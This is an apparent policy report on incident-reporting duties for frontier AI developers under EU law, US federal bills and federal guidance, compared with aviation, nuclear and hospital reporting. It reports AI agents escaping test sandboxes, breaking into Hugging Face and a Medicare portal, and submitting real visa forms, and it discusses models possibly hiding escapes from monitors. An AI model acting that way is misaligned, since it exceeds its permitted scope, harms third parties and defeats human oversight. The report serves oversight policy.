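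The uncertainty has already affected which reports the AI Office receives. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI, which had formally reported an earlier incident, had filed no formal report on a later security incident known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company, and adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

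### Whether the Act covers testing before release

Even if the attack was a serious incident, the Act may not apply to it. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He said its drafters had not envisaged agents escaping during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of the Euronews report, also quotes him as calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that a company has put into service.

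An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, which operates worldwide, and said the attack affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

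The comparison shows why a regulator should care about an escape, but Scannell's reading of the wording is stronger, at least for a model that OpenAI had never released. The exemption depends on whether a company has put the model on the market, and an escape doesn't do that. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials of a system in its intended use, which doesn't describe an accidental break-in well.

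The Commission's position is stronger for models already on sale. If OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU in July, it would have difficulty classifying its tests of that model as pre-market testing. But nearly all the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model, so the Commission might have firm authority over only a small part of the incident.

The Commission could also base a case on risk management. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The mention of development would mean little if the Act ignored everything that happens before release. But OpenAI could reply that the duty applies only once a model reaches the market, and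 then covers how the company developed that model. No court has settled whether the duty applies before release.

Even if the Commission's approach prevailed, developers would have to report an escape only if it affected the EU market. OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal in Australia, so the EU might not be entitled to a report, even though European developers could learn as much from that breach as Australian ones. A duty to report escapes wherever they happened would close this gap, but lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to create one.

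### What the EU rules say about shared evaluation

In the Code's introductory principles, signatories recognize that working together can be efficient, and give sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure as an example. They don't commit to sharing either, so a signatory that kept all its tests and software to itself would not breach the Code or the Act.

The commitments on outside testing are firmer. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test each new frontier model, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Kodama and Chen list what evaluators should get, including adequate access to the model, documentation and computing power. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. If several developers hired the same evaluator, it could run the same tests on all their models, but the Code lets each developer choose its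 own.

One binding rule in Article 55 points toward common tests by requiring providers to evaluate their models using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Until an official standard exists, each company can largely decide for itself what satisfies this rule. The AI Office could narrow that freedom, because its tasks include developing evaluation tools, methods and benchmarks, according to the European Commission. The office has also held a workshop on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, which the Commission summarizes in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

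### Why a report to Brussels may stay there

Other developers have no right to see a serious-incident report. Under the Act, reports go to public authorities, which must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. GovAI points out that the EU system does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the industry. If OpenAI had sent the AI Office a complete and accurate account on July 21 but published nothing, Anthropic might not have searched its records two days later.

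The public has no right to the report either. Google, another signatory, waited nearly two months to disclose that its models had hacked three companies, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. The reporting duty would not have required Google to make a public statement any earlier.

Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with authorities in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. The AI Office could therefore warn a US agency about an American company's failure, but the agency would need the authority and the will to warn that company's competitors. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should have the power to pass such information to vulnerable companies.

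The AI Office also needs staff who can identify lessons in incident reports. Agence Europe reports that only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. An open letter to EU leaders, summarized by Uuk, objects that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and calls on the EU to build the capacity to check them. The office's scientific advisers have also raised the concern that many incidents may go unreported.

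The AI Office could share some of what it learns from a confidential report by building a test for the failure mode and giving it to every provider, without naming the company that filed the report or revealing how that company trains its models. This would fit the office's task of developing evaluation tools, but the Act doesn't require the office to use incident reports this way.

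## Federal bills and the federal reporting process

No U.S. federal law requires a frontier developer to report a safety incident. Members of Congress proposed two such laws in the summer of 2026, one shortly before the Hugging Face attack and one shortly after. Since October, the White House has pressed for reports through demands, guidance and offers of leniency.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

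Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill whose June 23 text sets no fixed computing threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, based on their capabilities or other measures. Companies that train such models would have to report incidents, as would companies that modify someone else's model enough to bring it over Commerce's threshold. The bill could cover some businesses that California's law leaves out, but no company would have to report until Commerce had written its rules.

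A developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that one of these has occurred:

- behavior suggesting that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access
- theft of model weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that a model is trying to send weights out by itself
- capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks
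- evidence that a model can, unprompted, materially speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety
- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- some near misses involving any of the above

Commerce could add to the list. None of these cases requires anyone to be hurt, and three concern what a model can do rather than what it has done, so developers would report some evaluation results as well as incidents.

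Under this bill, OpenAI might have owed a report more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. One of its teams saw around May 26 that agents had reached the internet without permission, so a report within seven days would have arrived by about June 2. The bill excludes behavior that appears solely because an evaluation was designed to elicit it, but OpenAI hadn't been testing whether agents would get onto the internet. OpenAI could have argued more persuasively that it didn't know about the incident, since the leaders in charge of incident response hadn't heard about it.

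The clause on behavior is so broad that it could overwhelm Commerce with reports. It sets no minimum severity, and agents often get around restrictions in small ways. Because the bill directs Commerce to minimize "undue reporting burden", officials would have to set a threshold themselves.

By contrast, the near-miss clause is narrow. It applies only if the event would have posed a serious risk and was prevented by something "unrelated to the safeguards, controls, or mitigations of the developer". An event may qualify if someone else's password stops an agent, but not if the developer's own firewall does. This makes little difference for unauthorized access, because the clause on behavior already covers failed attempts. But a developer might not have to report that its filter stopped someone on the verge of serious misuse, even though other developers would like to know which filters work.

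Each report must give any known or suspected cause, including failed safeguards, and the developer must send updates as it learns more. These reports would be much more useful than California's short statement. Commerce would also have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

Moran's bill would give companies strong protection in return. Reports would be exempt from federal and state public-records laws. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for addressing a danger to the public. The protection does not cover the incident itself, so a victim who gets the same facts from another source could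 still sue.

The ban on using reports to regulate a developer could expose new safety rules to lawsuits. If Commerce learned from one company's report that a common safeguard doesn't work, a rule based on that finding would also apply to the company that reported it, which might sue to block the rule. The public-safety exception probably permits such a rule and might also let Commerce warn other developers, but the bill doesn't require officials to warn anyone in the industry.

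Commerce could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a month's delay could in theory cost about $60 million. It could also demand records and sworn testimony to check compliance. SB 53 gives California's officials no comparable powers to check whether a company has failed to report incidents.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the attack. The bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, down from 15 days in the 269-page discussion draft it grew out of.

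Under the bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months would also need a public safety framework, an annual independent audit and an entry in a federal registry. A licensed verification organization would continuously assess the roughly five companies with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, in addition to these requirements.

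The bill's definition of a critical safety incident resembles the states' but drops their most restrictive condition. Loss of control and unauthorized access to model weights would both count even if nobody was hurt. Deception of the developer remains a category, and only the fourth category requires actual harm. An agent that leaves its sandbox has arguably escaped its developer's control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the events of May. But the bill doesn't define loss of control clearly, and a developer could argue that an escape it quickly stopped doesn't qualify.

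The FRONTIER Act would cover many more events than the state laws do, but the reports could contain just as little detail. A developer would have to give only the date, why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless later regulations required more. The officials receiving the report could not subpoena documents or witnesses. Members of the public, including employees, could also use the bill's confidential reporting channel, but the bill omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections.

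#### Audits and emergency orders

The bill links reporting to an emergency power. If the Secretary of Commerce finds in writing that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final order 90 days, and renewal requires a new finding. The developer gets a fast hearing where the government must prove its case. Violating an order can cost $10 million a day, and willful violations are crimes.

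Verification organizations would have 72 hours to refer such a risk to the Secretary. Incident reports would instead go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have no duty to pass them on. A frontier developer below the top tier would have no verification organization, so even an alarming report from it might go no further than the Under Secretary. The bill provides no money for the new office.

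The emergency power would apply only to catastrophic risks, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California's law. The Hugging Face attack would probably have required a report but not justified an emergency order. Reporting should have a much lower threshold because it is much less disruptive than shutting down a model.

Audits could also help officials interpret the number of reports. A developer might report fewer escapes because its models have stopped attempting them, or because training against detected escapes has taught the models to hide them. An auditor that ran its own tests would have some chance of finding out which had happened.

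| | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Commerce decides within 180 days | Anyone training a model above 10^26 operations |
| Reportable events | Specified behavior and capabilities, weight theft, some near misses | Access to weights, deception, loss of control, actual harm |
| Deadline | 7 days; less if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Secretary of Commerce | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
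| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records laws; limits on use against the developer | Confidential reporting channel |
| Enforcement | Up to $2 million per violation per day; subpoenas | Up to $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order |
| Status | Not enacted | Not enacted |

Both bills will expire if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on January 3, 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

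### One national rule or several state rules

The FRONTIER Act would also preempt, or override, state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the act would displace. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases.

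The practical case for one national reporting rule is good. From January, a developer may have to report the same event to three states, with deadlines of different lengths that start at different points. The incidents rarely have much to do with a particular state. OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal, and Anthropic's agents filed forms with the State Department. A federal office could also combine reports with classified intelligence. On reporting, the FRONTIER Act is also stronger than the laws it would replace, because it covers a loss of control even if it hurts nobody.

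Zephyr Teachout, in *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), objects to preemption as one of several requests from AI companies, which have also asked for a regulator that deals only with AI and immunity from laws against collusion. Teachout argues that all these requests "untether AI regulation from the law". The Electronic Privacy Information Center makes a related argument in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. That paper responds to a Senate proposal to limit technology firms' liability, not to the FRONTIER Act. Its concern about losing state enforcement still applies here, because state attorneys general could act even if the only agency in charge had no budget.

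The FRONTIER Act does not make preemption depend on the federal duties surviving. If a court struck down those duties, the ban on state rules might remain, and developers would then face neither the federal duties nor the preempted state rules. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that ends preemption if the federal duties are struck down.

Legislators could also weaken the definition before passing the bill. California's legislators weakened the one in SB 53 in its final weeks, but other states remained free to adopt a stronger one. If Congress narrowed the FRONTIER Act to cases of death or injury but kept preemption, no state could adopt a broader definition. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this problem, but developers would still have several sets of rules to follow. Preemption seems worth accepting only if Congress keeps the broad definition and gives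 Commerce the money and staff to use the reports.

### The White House accord and the demand for disclosure

At the end of September, President Donald Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A few days later, the White House launched the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

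The task force drew doubts from the start. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted that it did not include CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, was more hopeful, arguing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation can work if companies collaborate with government and others.

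On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other unintended actions, the Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents and quickly remedy any harm. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But a White House statement can't create a legal duty by itself, and Congress had not passed a law imposing one. Companies still had reasons to comply, including winning government contracts and avoiding harsher rules.

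The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15 (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It also put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents to federal officials (Hoefer). On November 12, Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*), so the standards were evidently still unfinished.

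Both bills would send reports to Commerce, while Michael works at the Pentagon. Defense officials have the clearances and technical staff to handle sensitive reports, but a company might be reluctant to describe its models' weaknesses to a department that also buys AI for military use. If Congress passes either bill, Michael's process may have to move or run alongside a second one.

### Control incidents and near misses

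The day after that first meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that the practices apply especially to unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident by three conditions ("SI", again, is the administration's term for AI):

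- "one or more SI agents takes significant uninstructed actions"
- those actions "compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures"
- the operator imposed these limits "to define the intended task scope or to ensure human oversight"

A near miss is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Unlike the definition in Moran's bill, this one doesn't depend on who or what prevented the incident.

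An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore count an agent's actions as instructed if it obeys commands hidden in a web page. They define a control incident by the source of the problem, which is the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, which is a computer system or its information. The Hugging Face attack was both. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment or sends a false tip to the police may cause a control incident without breaching any computer's security.

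Some cases remain hard to classify. For example, Anthropic's model attacked the real namesake of its fictional target. Anthropic could say that it had instructed the model to attack, but the exercise was supposed to stay inside a simulated network, so the model broke at least an implicit limit. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation, and the agencies have left a severity scale for later.

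The NSA's announcement (2026) describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent", but the guidance itself also covers actions that affect nobody outside the company. A developer should follow the guidance, because if it relied on the announcement it might ignore the message boards that OpenAI's agents built in May.

### Following the visa applications through the practices

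The visa applications are a useful test of the guidance because they did little harm, so most reporting laws would not cover them. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer writes that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Agents filed one incomplete application in May and 19 in August.

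The model went beyond its task without instructions, so these were control incidents if they were significant. Repeatedly sending false forms to a federal agency seems significant enough. Anthropic might have dismissed the single form in May as trivial, but it was at least a near miss, since the same task could produce more forms.

**Evidence.** The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyze evidence. Anthropic could find the forms only because it still had its test records months later. The next step is to work out why the model treated a live government site as an acceptable substitute, and to search for other tests in which a practice page failed to load. If Anthropic had done this in May, it might have prevented the applications in August.

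The guidance also calls for stopping undesired activity and checking containment before work resumes. Once staff have told them the risks, executives should take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). In June, OpenAI had based its decision on the advice of on-call staff.

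The eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties, in this case the State Department. The department received notice in early October, almost five months after the first form. It said nobody had compromised its systems and it had processed none of the applications. Only the department could establish that it had processed none, which is one reason to tell an affected organization even when the developer believes no harm was done.

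The ninth practice is to notify government. Although the affected party was a federal agency, a message to that agency alone would not be enough. The officials who process visas need to know which applications to discard, while those who study AI risks need to know how the agent behaved. A notice that reached only the visa office would do little to help the government recognize the same failure elsewhere. Michael's process could solve this by giving developers one place to report and making someone responsible for passing the information on.

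Anthropic published its account on October 9, which corresponds to the tenth practice. The account gave other developers enough information to check whether their own agents turn to live websites when a test page breaks, so Anthropic did not need to reveal how it trained the model.

Following the steps is harder when several companies share the work. An outside firm supplied the exercises in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies, so either firm might have assumed that the other would send the notices. NIST lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as future work. Until then, companies should state in their contracts who will send the notices.

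### Victims and ordinary security

In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. This is a fair criticism of any voluntary guidance for developers, because such guidance gives victims no enforceable right to a prompt warning, the agent's logs or compensation. It also depends on the developer noticing the incident and working out whom it affected. The recommended channel for reports from outsiders would not have helped Hugging Face at first, because the company didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

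The two bills are mainly about informing officials rather than victims. A single federal contact point for victims would help. It could compare their technical evidence with developers' reports and put them in touch with the relevant developer. A law could also set a deadline for warning victims, separate from the deadline for reporting to the government. Services Australia's experience with OpenAI suggests that a warning to those affected shouldn't have to wait for a full report.

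Others argue that companies could have avoided many incidents by following ordinary security standards. Johnson reports that cybersecurity experts have said the companies' test environments lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring. Many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have happened over the summer. The guidance draws on NIST's existing security framework and tells developers to restrict network access, ideally to a list of approved destinations, and to route it through a monitored gateway.

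Those measures would probably have prevented Meta's intrusion and Anthropic's four, and might have kept the visa forms from reaching the State Department. OpenAI's agents would have been harder to contain because they exploited unknown flaws to get out. But a monitor alerted staff two weeks before the attack, and ordinary incident response would call for stopping the run then. The standards would have done less to prevent the Medicare breach, since an agent researching medical spending needs access to outside websites.

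So the argument holds for most of the intrusions that companies have described in detail. But conventional security assumes that most legitimate users aren't trying to bypass the controls, whereas the guidance tells developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone and recommends independent auditors. Critics cited by Johnson ask why companies turn to small research groups such as METR and Redwood rather than established incident-response firms. An established firm would probably be better at tracing a break-in, but METR's staff know more about why a model might attempt one,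 so a serious investigation needs both.

### Liability for companies that report

A company that reports an incident may give regulators the evidence to punish it. At its November 12 meeting, the Force discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences", according to an administration statement reported by Reuters. These companies are potential victims of AI agents. The statement described options under discussion and did not announce a recommendation to limit AI developers' liability.

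On December 7, the White House followed with a written instruction telling regulators to "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and reporting, as quoted in Geller (2026), in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. Regulators should then do what the law allows to encourage companies to share information with the government and one another. Agencies have 12 months for this work and should propose ways to reduce the liability from voluntary reports, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*. Companies would remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report.

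Under the memo, a company that reports an incident now gets a safe harbor only if the relevant agency has changed its policy, and no agency is known to have done so yet. Even then, an agency can't waive claims that belong to a victim or a state. Because the memo concerns cybersecurity, a developer might get protection for reporting a break-in but not for reporting a false police tip, even though both could count as control incidents under the guidance.

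An existing law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, offers narrower protection to companies that exchange information about digital threats. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap measure keeps these protections in place until December 11, and that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend them through 2035. Stan writes that the protections lapsed in January, but DiMolfetta and Reuters both describe the law as still in force in November. If the law expires, companies will lose an important legal protection for sharing information just as agencies are trying to encourage more of it.

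For now, the binding incident-reporting duties written for frontier developers come from California and the EU, and those in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1. Federal guidance can still gain legal force indirectly. A court hearing a negligence case could use the ten practices as evidence of what a careful developer would have done, so Michael's unfinished standards could matter before Congress passes anything. California could also accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, which would bind any developer that chose it.

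## Reporting in aviation, nuclear power and hospitals

Pilots, nuclear plant operators and hospital staff have filed incident reports for decades, and proposals for AI incident reporting borrow from all three industries. Emil Michael's team is still working out how AI developers should report incidents to the federal government.

The American aviation reporting system grew out of a mistake that two airline crews made six weeks apart. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that investigators learned a crew from another airline had earlier made the same mistake and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines. AOPA's *Secret is safe*,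 an article from a pilots' association, identifies the airline as United. United had reported the incident to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, but the FAA said it didn't know what to do with the information.

### One report through NASA's system

The FAA started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. Pilots have good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licenses, so the FAA asked NASA, which cannot punish them, to collect the reports. NASA calls its part the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the rules.

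Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart at night, descends 1,000 feet too low and climbs back before anything happens. The pilot can report the event on a NASA form, as can a controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else who knew about it. NASA's analysts, who include retired controllers and mechanics as well as pilots, first check whether the report concerns a crime, an accident or an urgent hazard.

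The pilot's name and contact details are on a separate strip of the form so that an analyst can call with questions. NASA stamps the date on the strip, returns it to the pilot as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the pilot or the other people in the report, and they replace the airport's name with "ZZZ".

If the chart could mislead other crews, NASA sends an alert to people or agencies that can correct the hazard. By September 2017, NASA had received more than 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts, or about one for every 234 reports. It was receiving about 378 reports every working day. NASA's experience weakens the objection that near-miss reports would overwhelm an AI agency, provided the agency has expert readers and doesn't try to investigate every report.

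The FAA may not use the pilot's report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot. It may still learn about the low descent from radar and find that the pilot broke a rule. Even then, it imposes no fine or suspension if the pilot can use the stamped strip to prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days. This exemption applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

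Reports about accidents and crimes also lose their confidentiality, and NASA passes them to the authorities with names attached. The FAA says nobody has breached the confidentiality of any other report since NASA began running the system.

AOPA acknowledges that some people file reports purely out of concern for safety and others to avoid a penalty. The number of reports therefore depends partly on how much pilots fear the FAA, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean flying has become more dangerous.

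### Accidents and the National Transportation Safety Board

An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency independent of the FAA, of an accident. The same duty covers certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody was hurt. The operator must also preserve the wreckage and relevant records.

The NTSB investigates, publishes what it considers the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or order it to change anything. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts, but the NTSB alone decides which questions to ask and what caused the accident. After the TWA crash, its investigators found the other airline's near miss even though it was not part of the accident.

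Aviation needs both NASA's reporting system and the NTSB because people tell NASA about small mistakes they would not volunteer to an investigator, while the NTSB can examine an accident without the airline's consent. OpenAI, by contrast, negotiated the scope of the METR and Redwood inquiry. An investigator with the NTSB's independence could have asked why staff let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert.

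### How nuclear plants share their experience

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Eighteen months earlier, a similar malfunction had occurred at Davis-Besse in Ohio. *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #9* (Lochbaum, 2013) calls the two reactors nearly identical. At both plants a relief valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The Davis-Besse crew found the open valve in about 20 minutes, but the Three Mile Island crew, whom nobody had warned about the earlier malfunction, took more than two hours.

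The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring each plant operator to screen reports from the whole industry, decide which ones could apply to its plant and build the lessons into its training. US plants alone produced several thousand reports a year, so it would have been expensive for every company to read them all.

The industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident, and INPO offered to do the first screening of event reports for all plants. The NRC's *Use of INPO SEE-IN Program* (1982), a letter to plant owners, endorsed the plan because it would eliminate duplicate evaluations and save each company from hiring a large staff. Plants send their reports to INPO, whose analysts select the significant ones and distribute the lessons. Each plant must still work out what to change and make sure the change happens.

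INPO also included reactor suppliers and engineering firms in its network, which makes sense because one supplier's fault can recur at many plants. AI developers that share testing vendors could include those vendors in a reporting network too.

The state AI laws require developers to report their own incidents but not to study anyone else's. The NRC's rule served both purposes, because a plant that had to learn from other plants' failures needed those plants to share them.

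INPO also sends teams that include staff from other plants to each site about every two years to watch people work and compare what they see with INPO's standards. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which does similar work internationally, expects members to carry out the recommendations in its most important reports. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* explains that its visiting teams then check how well members have done so. An AI developer could easily read a warning about open internet connections and do nothing, so a follow-up visit may be as useful as the warning.

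Plant owners had several reasons to accept this scrutiny. The NRC already required them to study other plants' events, and INPO offered a cheaper way to do it. They also had substantial control over INPO, whose board in 2007 consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents from its member utilities. Another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant, a danger referred to in the title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a history of the industry after Three Mile Island. Federal law also made reactor owners share the cost of a very large accident, so a careful company could end up paying for another's carelessness.

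Rees interviewed well over a hundred people and credits INPO with a major part in improving an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. But INPO keeps its detailed plant reviews confidential, so the public cannot check much of this. The NRC also continued to inspect plants and kept the power to shut them down. INPO's record is therefore weak support for letting AI companies regulate themselves without a strong regulator.

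### How much hospitals fail to report

Researchers can measure what hospital reporting systems miss by comparing incident reports with patients' medical records. *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported...* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011) used 5,375 records from 14 Dutch hospitals, about half of them from a sample of patients who had died. Nurses looked for warning signs such as an unplanned return to the operating room, and two doctors then judged independently whether medical care had harmed the patient. The researchers searched staff incident reports, patient complaints and legal claims for the same events.

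*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar review in Sweden of 20 randomly chosen records a month for four years. In the United States, the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined harm to a national sample of patients in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Its 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, also counted events that hospitals had found through record reviews and patient monitoring.

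| Study | Harmful events examined | Share missing from the hospital's system |
|---|---|---|
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 498 | 98 percent missing from staff reports; 96.4 percent from all reports, complaints and claims |
| Rutberg and colleagues | 271 | 93.7 percent missing from staff reports |
| HHS OIG, 2012 | Events among patients discharged in October 2008 | An estimated 86 percent missing from staff reports |
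| HHS OIG, 2025 | 266 | 49 percent missing from any system; another 16 percent unclear |

The 2025 study counted more ways of finding an event, so the lower figure in the last row doesn't show that staff had become better at reporting. The other three studies differ in country, method and definition of harm, but in all of them staff left the great majority of cases unreported. The Swedish hospital's system received 24,834 reports in those four years, so an agency shouldn't take a steady flow of reports as evidence that it hears about most incidents.

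The American studies also examined why events went unreported. In 2012, administrators said that staff had not thought 61 percent of all harmful events were reportable. Another 25 percent were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. In the 2025 study, staff had not considered 46 percent of the missed events to be harm, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals were no better at recording severe events than temporary ones, which is a reason to doubt that a narrow legal definition would capture the important cases and leave out only trivial ones.

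Even when the law required hospitals to report patient harm, they often did not. Hospitals had recorded 94 of the 266 events, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 of those to outside authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that they reported only five. Fifteen is a small number, but the hospitals already knew about these events. They had also investigated only 17 of the 48 recorded events for which the inspector general had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

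AI developers have an advantage here because their test logs can serve the same purpose as medical records. An auditor could take a random sample of a developer's test runs, count the reportable events and check how many the company had reported. Anthropic's wide search of its transcripts was a review of this kind, but Anthropic did it itself. The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, recommends software that monitors electronic records for harm in near real time. AI developers already have similar software, though it is far from reliable.

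### Whether reporting prevents accidents

The evidence from hospitals is discouraging. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies and found some changes in how hospitals worked, but little evidence that patients were harmed less. It also found no strong evidence that reporting systems detect errors better than other methods. At the hospital Rutberg and colleagues studied, the rate of harm didn't fall over four years, despite thousands of reports a year and several safety campaigns.

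These systems also take a lot of staff time. English hospitals and other health services sent a national system 612,414 incident reports in six months. Stavropoulou and colleagues cite an estimate that filling in the forms took the work of 1,184 full-time employees. Their review suggests that reporting works better when the criteria for an incident are explicit and when clinical teams, rather than a central department, run the system.

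Aviation has become much safer, and many experts give its reporting systems part of the credit. Some individual reports clearly helped, because getting a misleading chart corrected removes a hazard. It is much harder to show how many accidents the system as a whole has prevented, because other safety measures were introduced over the same period. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground, and engines, navigation, simulators and crew training improved in the following decades. NASA's system was also open to all US airlines at once, so researchers can't compare similar airlines with and without it.

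The effect of incident reporting is also hard to measure in nuclear power. After Three Mile Island, plants shared more information, but they also got new rules, better control rooms and more training. Rees's interviews help explain how managers changed their behavior, but they can't isolate the effect of shared reports. Severe reactor accidents are also so rare that many years without one are weak evidence that reporting works.

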